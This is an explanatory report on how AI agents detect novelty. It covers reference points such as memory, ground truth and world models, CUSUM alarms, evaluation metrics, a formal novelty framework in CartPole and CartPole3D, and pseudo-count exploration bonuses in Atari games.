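# How AI agents detect novelty: memory, ground truth and world models as reference points

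## What novelty means and what detecting it requires

Novelty detection is recognising that a situation differs from those an agent has met before, or from those its designers prepared it for. An agent here is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that operates a computer. An agent's knowledge applies only to a limited range of conditions, whether engineers wrote it by hand or an algorithm learned it from data. Outside that range, the agent usually keeps acting, and its output doesn't show that the conditions are unfamiliar.

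Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, gives the example of an unmanned underwater vehicle built for coastal water near the surface. The vehicle enters a new region, where unfamiliar kelp can foul its propellers, strong currents drag it off course and sonar echoes come back distorted. Near a volcanic vent, it meets upward currents and chemical reactions that degrade its batteries. Suppose the vehicle veers right while its controller commands a straight course. It cannot tell from a position reading alone whether anything has changed, because it needs something to compare the reading with.

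The vehicle could check whether its log of earlier missions contains this combination of position, heading and speed. It could also use a model of its own motion to predict where its thrusters should have carried it by now, and compare that with its actual position. An oceanographer with an accurate chart of the currents could compare the actual sea with the one the designers assumed. These checks use three possible reference points: memory, a model's prediction, and ground truth, meaning the actual state and rules of the world. The results can disagree. If the vehicle once visited this spot on purpose, the log contains a match while the motion model still shows an error. The vehicle could resolve the disagreement with the chart, but it has no access to it.

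### The agent loop

Much of the research comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the world's current state and selects an action using its policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures success at the task. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

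The standard formalism, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. P describes the dynamics of the process. When observations reveal only part of the state, as with most physical agents, the process is "partially observable". A policy returns an action for any observation, including those not seen in training. It need not predict the next state, so a change in P can go undetected.

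Detecting novelty is harder for an agent than for a program that sorts photographs. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that an agent's actions help produce its later inputs. For example, a weak thruster puts the underwater vehicle in an unusual position, the vehicle makes an unusual correction, and a minute later it is somewhere it has never been, even though the sea has not changed.

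### Two meanings of one word

In research on exploration, a novel state is one the agent has rarely or never visited. In *Novelty is not surprise*, for instance, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) compute novelty from how often a person has seen a state, and treat it as a kind of reward that draws people towards the unfamiliar. This novelty decreases with each visit and does not imply that the world has changed.

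Open-world research studies agents whose surroundings change after training, and it uses "novelty" to mean the change itself. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton et al., 2025) defines novelties as sudden, permanent changes in what the agent observes or in the environment's dynamics, which arise after training and which the agent could not anticipate. A vehicle's first trip into an uncharted cove is therefore novel to an exploration researcher but not to an open-world researcher. If the current in the vehicle's home harbour reverses permanently, an open-world researcher would call that a novelty even before the vehicle enters a state it hasn't visited.

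Langley defines open-world learning as a problem in which an agent architecture relies on expertise that is good enough for a range of environments, but the agent has limited experience with an environment where sudden, unannounced changes degrade its performance. The task is to find when the changes occurred and what revised expertise would support acceptable performance. He assumes that the changes are reasonably stable, and that the agent must revise its expertise faster than the environment changes. In *Introduction to open-world AI*, Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) keep the core of this definition and contrast open-world learning with ordinary reinforcement learning, which succeeds when an agent has the time and experience to retrain. An open-world agent has little of either, and cannot wait for its developers to send an update.

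These definitions differ on whether a change must degrade performance to count as novelty. Langley and Holder's group say it must, while Zollicoffer's group count any lasting, unanticipated shift. Zollicoffer and colleagues reject monitoring rewards alone, which the narrower definition might seem to justify, because in a dangerous setting a fall in reward may come too late to act on. The narrower definition still has some merit. Holder and colleagues report that in SAIL-ON, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023, some agents kept performing well simply because their method did not depend on the detail that had changed. How well an agent coped did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the novelty.

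Novelty in both senses differs from anomalies and out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Strictly, an anomaly is a one-off departure from the normal, such as a sensor glitch, after which the old regularities hold again. OOD data do not come from the probability distribution behind the training data. A freak sonar echo can be OOD even though nothing lasting has happened.

The literature uses the term more loosely than this. Burachas, Grigsby and colleagues, in *Metacognitive Mechanisms for Novelty Processing*, find that machine-learning papers apply "novelty" to single anomalous observations, changes in the environment and changes of task. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers often use "anomaly detection" and "out-of-distribution detection" interchangeably, and propose sorting cases by what changes.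 A sensory anomaly alters the observations but not the dynamics, while a semantic anomaly alters the dynamics. Many of the "anomalies" in benchmarks for this kind of detection last until the end of the episode (one run of the task), so they are closer to open-world novelty than to a momentary glitch.

### Novelty and surprise

*Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) distinguishes novelty from surprise by the mechanism that detects each. An agent detects novelty by searching its memory, and an observation is novel when memory contains nothing close enough to it. Surprise requires a predictor, because it is the mismatch between what the agent predicted and what it then observed. Even a familiar observation can be surprising. A prediction also usually concerns a particular moment, whereas a memory search works the same way at any moment.

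Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between novelty and surprise with a kitchen. Someone who knows that a room-mate has sent the fridge away for repair comes home to a kitchen without it. The arrangement is novel but not surprising. If the repair instead takes a single afternoon, the person expects a gap but finds the fridge back in its old place. This is surprising because it contradicts their prediction, even though nothing in the room is new.

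Their experiment produced surprise without novelty. Twelve participants searched for a goal image in a network of ten images, moving between them by clicking one of four buttons under each. After participants had found the goal five times, the researchers swapped two of the images without telling them. Both images were familiar by then, but the learned transitions into and out of them no longer held. Participants needed 68 actions on average to find the goal again, compared with 118 in their first search. In the model the researchers fitted to these choices, novelty drove the initial exploration and surprise sped up learning after the swap. Twelve people are a small sample for claims about human behaviour in general, but the formal distinction doesn't depend on them, because novelty is calculated from how often a state has occurred and surprise from the probability that a learned model gives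 to a transition.

Barto and colleagues are less sure that novelty can occur without surprise. They write that surprise "perhaps always" accompanies novelty, because an agent that constantly predicts must have predicted something other than an item it has no representation of. This argument doesn't seem to apply to the kitchen, since its parts are all familiar and a person can picture the new arrangement beforehand. The psychologist D. E. Berlyne called this relative novelty, and used "absolute novelty" for cases where some feature has never occurred before. The argument is persuasive for absolute novelty, if the agent does predict constantly.

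Barto and colleagues also object to the machine-learning habit of treating anything with a low estimated probability as novel. An event that happened once, long ago, gets a low probability but may still be vividly familiar when it recurs, so a detector built this way is likely to confuse rare events with new ones. They accept that the method may be good engineering but reject it as an account of novelty.

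### What a detector needs

Whatever the reference point, several conditions have to hold before an alarm can mean anything.

The change must reach the agent's observations. If the water near the vent corrodes the vehicle's batteries and no sensor measures voltage, no algorithm can help until the motors slow down. Zollicoffer and colleagues note that an agent may not encounter a novelty at once, and that the effect may become apparent only after several actions. (Hence the distinction, which the pole-balancing work makes precise, between novelty in the world, in the observations and for the agent.)

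The reference point must cover what is normal. If a vehicle's log contains only calm-weather missions, the first storm will look novel, even if the designers built the vehicle for storms. Normal runs are easier to collect in simulation. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) tested detectors on simulated robots and control problems and recorded 10,000 normal runs for each environment, far more than a robot at sea will have.

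A score must measure the right difference. In one of the tests by Mittag and colleagues, the detector receives each observation up to ten steps late. Each delayed observation could have occurred in a normal run, so a detector that scores observations one at a time cannot detect the delay. It must compare each observation with the preceding observations or actions.

A detector needs a rule for turning scores into an alarm, and the simplest is a threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that choosing a threshold requires at least some knowledge of the anomalies to come, which contradicts the premise that nobody could anticipate them. Nasvytis and colleagues choose theirs from normal data alone, by fixing the share of normal episodes that may set off a false alarm. This only partly answers the objection, because a designer can use normal data to estimate how often false alarms will occur,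 but not whether a real change will push the score past the threshold.

Finally, a detector must get enough evidence while that evidence is still useful. Danesh and Fern score the gap between a prediction and the observation made a fixed number of steps later, called the horizon. With a horizon of one step, their detector did badly on a slowly drifting sensor, because hardly any drift builds up in a single step. Horizons of ten or twenty steps helped considerably. But a detector with a twenty-step horizon cannot respond in fewer than twenty steps, and for faults with an immediate effect, the longer horizon mostly made the results worse.

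### From scores to an alarm

A threshold on single scores takes no account of history. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead. In the form that Mittag and colleagues give,

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − v − k).

Here e_t is the novelty score at step t, v is the average score under normal conditions, and k is an allowance for ordinary fluctuation (the slack). The total g_t grows when the score exceeds v + k and shrinks when the score is below that level, but never drops below zero. The alarm sounds when g_t exceeds a threshold h.

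This example uses v = 1, k = 0.5 and h = 3 with two invented series of scores. One has a single spike at step 3, while in the other the scores rise at step 3 and stay up.

| Step | Spike: score | Spike: total g | Shift: score | Shift: total g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
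| 6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 (alarm) |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

The spike raises the total to 2.5, which is below the threshold, and the normal scores that follow lower it again. The lasting shift adds about 0.9 to the total at every step and triggers the alarm at step 6. A threshold on single scores could not detect the shift while ignoring the spike, because the shift's highest score is 2.6 and the spike's is 4.0.

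With these settings, a single spike can still trigger the alarm if it scores above 4.5, and so can a second spike of 4.0 at step 5, before the total has returned to zero. A lasting rise smaller than k, say from 1.0 to 1.4, may go undetected for a very long time because the total loses 0.1 per step on average. If the average score rises by d, and d is larger than k, the alarm takes roughly h / (d − k) steps to trigger. Raising h or k therefore reduces false alarms but delays detection.

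Nasvytis and colleagues use the CUSUM rule without slack and set the threshold from normal episodes, aiming for false alarms in 1 per cent of them. In the procedure as printed, the calibration leaves out the reset at zero that the live detector applies. The reset can only raise the total, so the true false-alarm rate may exceed the target. Their results also show that accumulating scores cannot make up for a score that misses the change. In one test the observation is a stream of random noise, and the only change is that successive values become correlated. The detector PEDM, which scores the error of a one-step prediction, could not tell the two kinds of noise apart. With CUSUM added, it still took an average of 200 steps, the length of an episode. Their own detector, DEXTER, computes statistics over the last ten observations. With the same rule, it needed 20 steps for one kind of correlation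 and 28 for another.

### False positives, delay and AUC

A false positive is an alarm when nothing has changed. The false positive rate depends heavily on what is counted. Danesh and Fern count the share of normal time steps with an alarm, Nasvytis and colleagues the share of normal episodes, and Holder and colleagues the share of trials with at least one alarm before the novelty. If a detector has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each step, it will raise at least one in 87 per cent of 200-step episodes.

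Detection delay is the number of steps or episodes between the first observable sign of a change and the alarm. Experimenters usually count from when they introduce the change, which gives the same delay only if its effects are visible immediately. Studies also differ in how they treat misses. Nasvytis and colleagues count a missed change as a delay equal to the full length of the episode. Holder and colleagues average the delay only over trials in which the agent raised no alarm before the novelty was introduced and detected it afterwards. A detector that catches only one easy case in ten can therefore have a short average delay, so they also report the fraction of trials with correct detections.

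AUC (or AUROC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen novel case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the "shift" series above, every score from step 3 onwards exceeds both earlier ones, so the AUC of the raw scores is 1. It would still be 1 if the designer had set a simple threshold at 5 and the alarm had never sounded.

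Nasvytis and colleagues tested PEDM under a severe force disturbance. Its raw scores ranked disturbed steps above normal ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0 on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, and 0.98 on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. With CUSUM added, it took 1.1 steps to raise the alarm on Cartpole but about 200, the whole episode, on Reacher, because the running total did not cross its threshold in time. Danesh and Fern's best detector had the opposite problem on Acrobot, a task with a two-jointed swinging arm. It had a perfect AUC for sensor faults but raised the alarm at 9 per cent of normal steps.

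CUSUM can have a poor AUC. In the lunar-lander simulation that Mittag and colleagues used, its AUC averaged 0.495 over nine kinds of disturbance, no better than guessing. CUSUM is designed to detect lasting disturbances, and all nine lasted until the end of the episode, so the more likely cause is the score it was adding up.

None of these three measures is enough on its own to rank detectors. A detector can avoid all false positives by never raising an alarm, or avoid all delay by always raising one. A high AUC indicates that a good threshold may exist, but not what it is. All three measures also require knowing when the change took place. In an experiment, the researcher knows this because they introduced the change. Nobody records when changes occur for the vehicle near the vent, and its designers have to set the threshold beforehand, using missions they believe were normal.

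## Ground truth as the reference in a pole-balancing task

An experimenter who writes a simulation can know its full state, which is impossible for a real environment such as the sea. In CartPole, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, that state is small enough to list completely. A cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to its top, and at each step the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) uses CartPole to illustrate definitions of novelty that apply to any agent. The definitions separate a change in the world from its effect on the observations, and both of these from the agent's own judgment of whether something is novel.

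### What the world contains and what the agent sees

The true state of a CartPole world, w, consists mainly of these quantities:

| Quantity | Normal value | Visible to the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 9.8 | No |
| Mass of the cart | 1.0 | No |
| Mass of the pole per unit length | 0.1 | No |
| Length of the pole | 1.0 | No |
| Force of each push | 10.0 | No |
| Horizontal force on the cart | 0 | No |
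| Time between updates | 0.02 seconds | No |
| Cart position | starts between −0.05 and 0.05 | Yes |
| Cart velocity | starts between −0.05 and 0.05 | Yes |
| Pole angle | starts between −0.05 and 0.05 | Yes |
| Angular velocity of the pole | starts between −0.05 and 0.05 | Yes |

The state also includes the limits of the task. The agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

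The perceptual operator, P, turns a world state w into an observation x, so that x = P(w). In CartPole, P discards everything except the four visible numbers. On a robot, P would include the sensors and any processing of their data, all of which the framework places outside the agent. The settings of P are part of the world state, so a sensor that wears out counts as a change in the world.

Two worlds can differ and still produce the same observation. A stationary cart with its pole upright gives the same four numbers under the Moon's gravity as under the Earth's. The agent can notice the difference only over several observations, when the pole starts to tilt and falls more slowly than it would on Earth.

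### World, observation and agent novelty

A world state w̌ is a world novelty at time t if

min over w in E_{t−1} of D_w(w, w̌) > δ_w.

E_{t−1} is the record of all world states the agent has been through up to the previous step. The dissimilarity function D_w returns a non-negative number for how much two states differ with respect to the task, and δ_w is a threshold. Because the formula takes the minimum, a single similar state anywhere in the past is enough to make the present one familiar.

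Suppose D_w is the difference in gravity and δ_w is 0.5, and an agent has encountered episodes with gravity at 9.8 and 12. An episode at 11.8 is not novel, because it is only 0.2 from 12. An episode at 10.9 falls between the two familiar values but is still novel, because it is 1.1 from each.

The record has to stop at t − 1, because otherwise the present state would match itself and the minimum would always be zero. The formula in the preprint of the framework, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2021), mistakenly includes the present state in the record, and the published version corrects this.

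Boult and colleagues call the record E the "experience tensor". The name can mislead, because E contains what happened to the agent, not what the agent remembers. It includes the gravity and push force of every past episode, which the agent never observed. An agent that forgets each episode when it ends has as long an experience tensor as one that stores everything. World novelty therefore depends on ground truth, and in general only an oracle, someone with access to both E and D_w, can establish it. In CartPole, the experimenter can act as the oracle by reading the simulator's settings.

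Observation novelty uses the same formula, but its function D_o and threshold δ_o apply to states as they appear through the perceptual operator. The comparison can include consecutive observations, so a change in the dynamics can count as novel even if each observation is ordinary on its own. The agent still can't run this test, because agents rarely store all their inputs and have at best a learned or hand-written approximation of D_o.

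Agent novelty is novelty as judged by the agent itself. In the framework, an agent maps each observation, together with its current internal state, to a new internal state and an action. The designer may reserve some internal states to mean that the world is novel. An observation is an agent novelty if it leads to one of these states, or if the agent cannot map it to any internal state. An agent that confidently assigns a strange observation to the wrong familiar state has not registered a novelty.

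### How the three can disagree

Each kind of novelty can be present or absent independently of the others, which gives eight combinations. The names in the table come from Boult and colleagues, but most of the CartPole examples are this report's own.

| World | Observation | Agent | Name | Case in CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous | The pushes become stronger and the agent raises an alarm |
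| Yes | Yes | No | Ignored | The pushes become stronger and the agent carries on |
| Yes | No | Yes | Imperceptible | A hidden cart changes and the agent happens to raise an alarm |
| Yes | No | No | Imperceptible and ignored | A hidden cart changes and the agent carries on |
| No | Yes | Yes | Faux | A glitch garbles the pole angle and the agent raises an alarm |
| No | Yes | No | Faux and ignored | A glitch garbles the pole angle and the agent carries on |
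| No | No | Yes | Faux | The agent raises an alarm in an ordinary episode |
| No | No | No | No novelty | An ordinary episode |

Boult and colleagues give the example of a second cart and pole in the simulation, which the agent cannot see and which never touches the first. If the second pole doubles in length, the world has changed and D_w is above zero. But the four visible numbers evolve exactly as before, so D_o is zero and no algorithm could detect the change.

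Faux novelty is the opposite case. Boult and colleagues give the example of a transmission glitch that corrupts the view of a scene the agent has seen before. In CartPole, the equivalent would be a reading of 90 degrees when the pole is almost upright. An alarm here is a false positive when judged against ground truth, but the agent has responded correctly to the data it received. A false alarm in an ordinary episode is also labelled "faux", but in that case the detector is at fault.

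An ignored novelty is any world novelty or observation novelty that the agent does not register, whether or not it could have. Ignoring novelty can be harmless. For example, an agent whose designer set aside no internal states for novelty may ignore every change and still keep the pole up.

### Regret and nuisance novelty

To express whether a change matters, the framework adds regret, the loss an agent incurs beyond what the best action would have cost:

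R(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a*).

Here a is the action the agent took, a* is the optimal action, and ℓ is the loss. In CartPole, the loss is 1 if the next step takes the pole or the cart past its limit, and 0 otherwise. Regret therefore counts only avoidable failures, so it is zero at any step where the pole is going to fall whichever way the agent pushes.

Regret, like novelty, depends on the point of view. Observation regret compares an action with the best one available to an agent with the same observations, while world regret compares it with the best one given the true state. In ordinary CartPole the two are equal. They can differ if the world contains an invisible pendulum that hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it. An agent may choose the best push given everything it can see, and so have no observation regret, but still have world regret because an oracle that can see the pendulum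 would have pushed the other way.

Boult and colleagues call a novelty a "nuisance" when the two regrets differ significantly, and "managed" when it has little effect on regret. The unseen second cart is a managed novelty if the agent's only job is to balance the pole. If the experimenters also deduct points for failing to report the change, the cart becomes a nuisance novelty, because the agent loses points for missing something it could not observe. Boult and colleagues advise experimenters to avoid such cases or allow for them in the scoring.

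### Changes that are detectable and changes that do harm

To measure novelty in CartPole, Boult and colleagues needed a concrete dissimilarity function. The plain distance between two lists of numbers was unsuitable. It depends on the choice of units, and it treats a different starting angle as a difference between worlds, though the rules are the same. They chose instead to compare what two worlds do next from the same observed starting point:

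D_o(w, w̌) = average of ‖ P(T(M(w, x), a*)) − P(T(M(w̌, x), a*)) ‖².

The function M puts the same four visible numbers, x, into both worlds and leaves their hidden quantities unchanged. T then advances each world by one step under the same action, and P extracts the new visible numbers. The action is the one an optimal agent for the first world would take, and the average covers the states this agent meets in the second world. The result is the agent's expected error in predicting one step ahead if it assumes it is in the first world while acting in the second. Any two states of the same world have a dissimilarity of zero.

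The standard CartPole equations indicate the rough size of this error. If the cart is at rest and the pole upright, one push of force 10 produces a cart velocity of 0.195 and an angular velocity of −0.293. A push of force 12 produces 0.234 and −0.351. The squared differences add up to about 0.005. Stronger gravity would add to the error only once the pole leans, because gravity does not turn a perfectly upright pole. This is one reason to average the error over many states.

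The agent in the experiment was close to optimal but could not adapt. At each step, it simulated both pushes using fixed values for gravity, masses and forces, and chose the push that would bring the pole nearer to upright. Boult and colleagues placed such agents in worlds where the push force or horizontal force differed from the assumed value, and averaged the prediction errors over 20 random starting states. For both forces, the error grew with the gap between the assumed value and the true one.

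Within broad limits, a wrong value for the push force or gravity did not lower performance. At the lower limit, the pushes were too weak to counter gravity, and at the upper limit a single push threw the pole out of range. But a horizontal force on the cart lowered performance more the further it was from the value the agent assumed. Once this force exceeded the push force of 10, the pole was bound to fall.

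Boult and colleagues say a horizontal force does harm because it changes which action is right. The same reasoning explains why a change in the push force is harmless. The agent only compares two equal and opposite pushes. If both are stronger than it believes, its two predictions are off by the same amount, and the better push usually remains the better one. A horizontal force of 4 to the right, however, turns the two pushes into a net force of 14 to the right or 6 to the left, which can reverse the choice.

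Detecting a change is therefore separate from judging whether it does harm. A monitor that tracked only reward would miss the stronger pushes. One that tracked prediction errors would catch them, but the size of the error would not show whether the agent should act. Boult and colleagues propose using the regret of the non-adaptive agent in the changed world to decide. If the regret is zero, a near-optimal agent can safely ignore the change, and if it is positive, the agent can benefit from learning. Only an experimenter who can run the optimal agent in both worlds can use this test. It also does not cover changes that make the task impossible, because regret excludes unavoidable failures.

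### Detection without the oracle in CartPole3D

An agent cannot calculate the dissimilarity of two worlds, because it has no access to the second one's hidden values, but it can score the errors of its own predictions. *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector based partly on this idea, for a harder version of the task. In CartPole3D, the cart moves on a plane between walls, and flying balls may hit it. The agent can push the cart in one of four directions or not push it, and an episode lasts up to 200 steps.

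The researchers split into two teams. The evaluation team invented the novelties and acted as the oracle, while the control team built the agent without knowing the novelties in advance. The agent looks ahead by setting a copy of the simulator to the observed state and trying each action for one or two steps. It favours actions that keep the pole upright and the balls at a distance. The copy never matches the real state exactly, because the agent receives only truncated positions and velocities. The copy's predictions are therefore slightly wrong even when nothing has changed, so the detector has to separate ordinary errors from those that suggest a novelty.

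It does this with 64 variables, of which 34 describe where the objects start, 9 describe velocities, and 21 are prediction errors for positions, velocities and the pole angle. The control team recorded all of them over the first 40 steps of 3,000 normal trials, then fitted a curve to only the 100 most extreme values of each variable.

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of once-in-a-century floods. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett theorem, concerns the maximum of many independent values. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges as the sample grows, the limit must belong to one of three families. A designer can therefore model the extremes without knowing the shape of the whole distribution. For quantities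 with a fixed bound, the right family is the Weibull.

From a fitted Weibull curve with location μ, scale σ and shape ξ, the threshold for a chosen probability p is

δ = μ + σ(−ln(1 − p))^{1/ξ}.

For example, with μ = 0.1, σ = 0.05, ξ = 2 and p = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.21. The control team overstate their case when they claim that this approach removes the uncertainty of assuming a particular distribution. They use the Weibull for all 64 variables because it worked well enough, but they concede that some, such as maximum velocity, have no obvious bound and might suit another family better.

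At each step, the detector adds up the probabilities from the 64 curves. A single high total means little, as a collision with a ball can cause one in a normal world. The detector therefore looks at the totals from a whole episode and compares their mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t with the normal values μ_n and σ_n, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

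KL = ln(σ_n / σ_t) + (σ_t² + (μ_t − μ_n)²) / (2σ_n²) − 1/2.

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and 2 if the mean rises by two normal standard deviations while the spread stays the same. The detector accumulates this evidence across episodes, much as CUSUM accumulates scores. Very short episodes have too few steps for a good estimate, so the control team also raise the probability of novelty after several failures in a row, by an amount they call ad hoc.

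For comparison, they built a second detector that was identical except that it used a Gaussian (normal) distribution for each variable. Its first version raised a false alarm in every trial. The version they report counts a value as an outlier only if it is at least three standard deviations from the mean.

The evaluation team tested changes to the balls (such as their number or size), to the balls' movement (such as aiming at the cart), to relations between objects, and to interactions. Each trial began with some normal episodes. Delays are measured in episodes, and "performance still normal" is the share of trials in which the Weibull agent balanced the pole about as well as before.

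| Change | Performance still normal | Weibull: detected | Weibull: delay | Gaussian: detected | Gaussian: false alarm | Gaussian: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | 93% | 100% | 3.8 | 72% | 28% | 2.7 |
| Movement | 46% | 100% | 8.6 | 77% | 23% | 4.9 |
| Relations | 99% | 3% | – | 0% | not reported | – |
| Interactions | 98% | 1% | – | 0% | not reported | – |

The Weibull detector raised no false alarms in any of the tests. For the balls and their movement, the Gaussian detector's correct detections and false alarms add up to 100 per cent, so it missed none of these changes, and its only errors were alarms raised before the change took place. When it was right, it was also faster than the Weibull detector. The Weibull detector's only advantage is therefore that it raised fewer false alarms, and the experiment doesn't show how a Gaussian detector with a stricter cut-off than three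 standard deviations would have done.

Gaussian curves are likely to fit badly here, though. The walls put a hard limit on the balls' positions, and some other variables take large values much more often than they would under a Gaussian.

Both detectors failed on changes to relations and interactions. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues call these changes nuisance novelties and say that they are harder to detect because the agent performs as well as before. They define a novelty as a nuisance when the agent's failure rate stays within two standard deviations of normal but the evaluators' world regret does not. Normal performance alone cannot explain the misses, however, because the Weibull detector found every change to the balls, even though these changes left performance normal in 93 per cent of trials.

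Their other explanation, that the detector lacked the right variables, fits the results better. The control team had expected "relations" to mean changes such as a sloping floor or added friction, whose effects may have been smaller than the simulator copy's errors. They had taken "interactions" to mean collisions with the cart. They now suspect that the evaluators changed how the balls behaved towards each other. The observations would have contained evidence of such a change, but the detector would have missed it because it pooled all the balls into a single set of minimum and maximum values.

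### Who chooses the dissimilarity and the threshold

The framework defines novelty only after someone has supplied the dissimilarity functions and thresholds. Boult and colleagues write of "theories" of novelty in the plural because each set of choices produces a different theory, and they note that any task has infinitely many.

The same event can therefore change category with the choice of D_o, even if the world and the agent stay the same. A moderately stronger push is an observation novelty when D_o is the one-step prediction error. It could count as imperceptible if D_o were the distance between single observations, because the positions, speeds and angles it produces might all be close to ones that had occurred before.

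Later work makes the choice separately for each task. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021) uses the data's labels to establish world novelty, and calculates dissimilarity from a confusion matrix, a table showing which classes a program mistakes for which. In the book *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult and Scheirer, 2024), from the SAIL-ON programme, the chapters on images, text and the board game Monopoly each define their own dissimilarity and regret. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, reduce the framework to a space of possible states, a dissimilarity measure and a record of observations. They too leave the measure open, so it may distinguish every kind of state or ignore differences irrelevant to the task.

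The designer has to choose which differences between states count, because a CartPole state includes the time, and a measure that counted every difference would make every moment novel. But choosing too early is risky. Boult and colleagues warn that novel states can affect a task in unpredictable ways, so a variable the designer dismissed as irrelevant may turn out to matter.

The threshold is a weaker point. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues criticise the 2021 paper for declaring the thresholds δ_w and δ_o without meaningful discussion of how to set them. Their Weibull curves give a way to set only the agent's own threshold. The evaluation team still decided what counted as a change in the world and how large it was.

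Their results suggest how far those judgements can diverge from what an agent measures. The evaluation team graded each kind of change as easy, medium or hard, assuming that a smaller dissimilarity in the world would make a change harder to detect. For changes in the balls' movement, the Weibull detector showed the reverse order, needing about 15 episodes to detect the easy cases and 4 for the hard ones. The hard cases also reduced performance the most. Among changes to relations, the detector caught only some of the hard cases and none of the easy or medium ones.

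In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues instead define something as novel to an agent if the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it knows. A mass spectrometer may be novel to a patient but not to the doctor who uses it. World novelty, as Boult and colleagues define it, also depends on the agent, but on its history rather than its knowledge.

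The two definitions give opposite answers in some cases. If a designer tells a CartPole agent about a sideways wind before it has ever met one, the first windy episode is still a world novelty by the 2021 definition, provided the wind exceeds the threshold. By Goel and colleagues' definition, it isn't novel if the agent can derive the wind's effects from what it was told. The answers reverse if an agent met the wind a thousand episodes ago and kept no trace of it. The experience tensor contains a match, so the wind is not a world novelty, but it is still novel by Goel and colleagues' definition if the agent has no knowledge of wind.

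## Memory of visited states as the reference in Atari games

An agent that judges novelty for itself has no access to the experience tensor, so it must keep its own record of the past. Exploration researchers have built several kinds of record, many of them for Atari 2600 games. In this research, a novel state is one that the agent has rarely or never visited. The novelty score becomes part of the agent's reward instead of triggering an alarm, so the agent learns to seek out unfamiliar states.

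In Montezuma's Revenge, the first level consists of 24 rooms full of traps, and the agent earns points only for events such as picking up a key or opening a door. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, note that these rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. An agent that presses buttons at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps, and leaves the first room once every few million. Until it scores, a reinforcement learner has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore add a bonus to the game's own reward:

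r_t = e_t + β i_t.

Here e_t is the reward from the game, i_t is the novelty score and β sets the weight of the bonus. The designer doesn't need to set a threshold, because a higher score makes a state more attractive to the agent. A wrong score still sends the agent to the wrong place.

### Visit counts and pseudo-counts

In a world with few states, the agent can record its number of visits N(x) to each state x in a table. A common bonus is proportional to 1/√N(x), because uncertainty about a state's rewards and transitions shrinks at that rate. A state with four visits earns half the bonus of a state with one.

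The table of counts does not work well for images. An Atari frame has 210 × 160 pixels with 128 possible values each, and moving an enemy one pixel to the left produces a different frame. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that the count of the current frame is almost always zero. Almost every frame therefore looks equally new, so the bonus does not guide the agent's exploration.

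They replaced the table with a density model, a program that assigns a probability to any frame based on the frames so far. Their model took greyscale images of 42 × 42 pixels and predicted each pixel from some of the others. A frame that shares most of its patterns with earlier frames gets a fairly high probability, even if that exact frame has never occurred.

A state's probability alone doesn't show how many times the state has been seen. A state seen 3 times in 10 and a state seen 300 times in 1,000 both have a probability of 0.3. After one more sighting, the first probability rises to 4/11, or about 0.364, while the second barely changes. Bellemare and colleagues use the size of this rise to recover the count.

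Let ρ be the probability of frame x before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability immediately afterwards. Suppose that both come from an unknown count N in an unknown total n, and that one more sighting adds one to each:

ρ = N / n and ρ′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1).

The first equation gives n = N/ρ. Putting this into the second gives ρ′(N/ρ + 1) = N + 1, and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

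N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

For the state seen 3 times in 10, ρ = 3/10 and ρ′ = 4/11. The numerator is 3/10 × 7/11 = 21/110, the denominator is 40/110 − 33/110 = 7/110, and N = 3, the true count. The formula also gives a pseudo-count for a frame the agent has never seen. If the frame resembles earlier ones, its probability might rise from ρ = 0.001 to ρ′ = 0.0015. Its pseudo-count is then about 2, so the agent treats the frame as if it had seen it twice.

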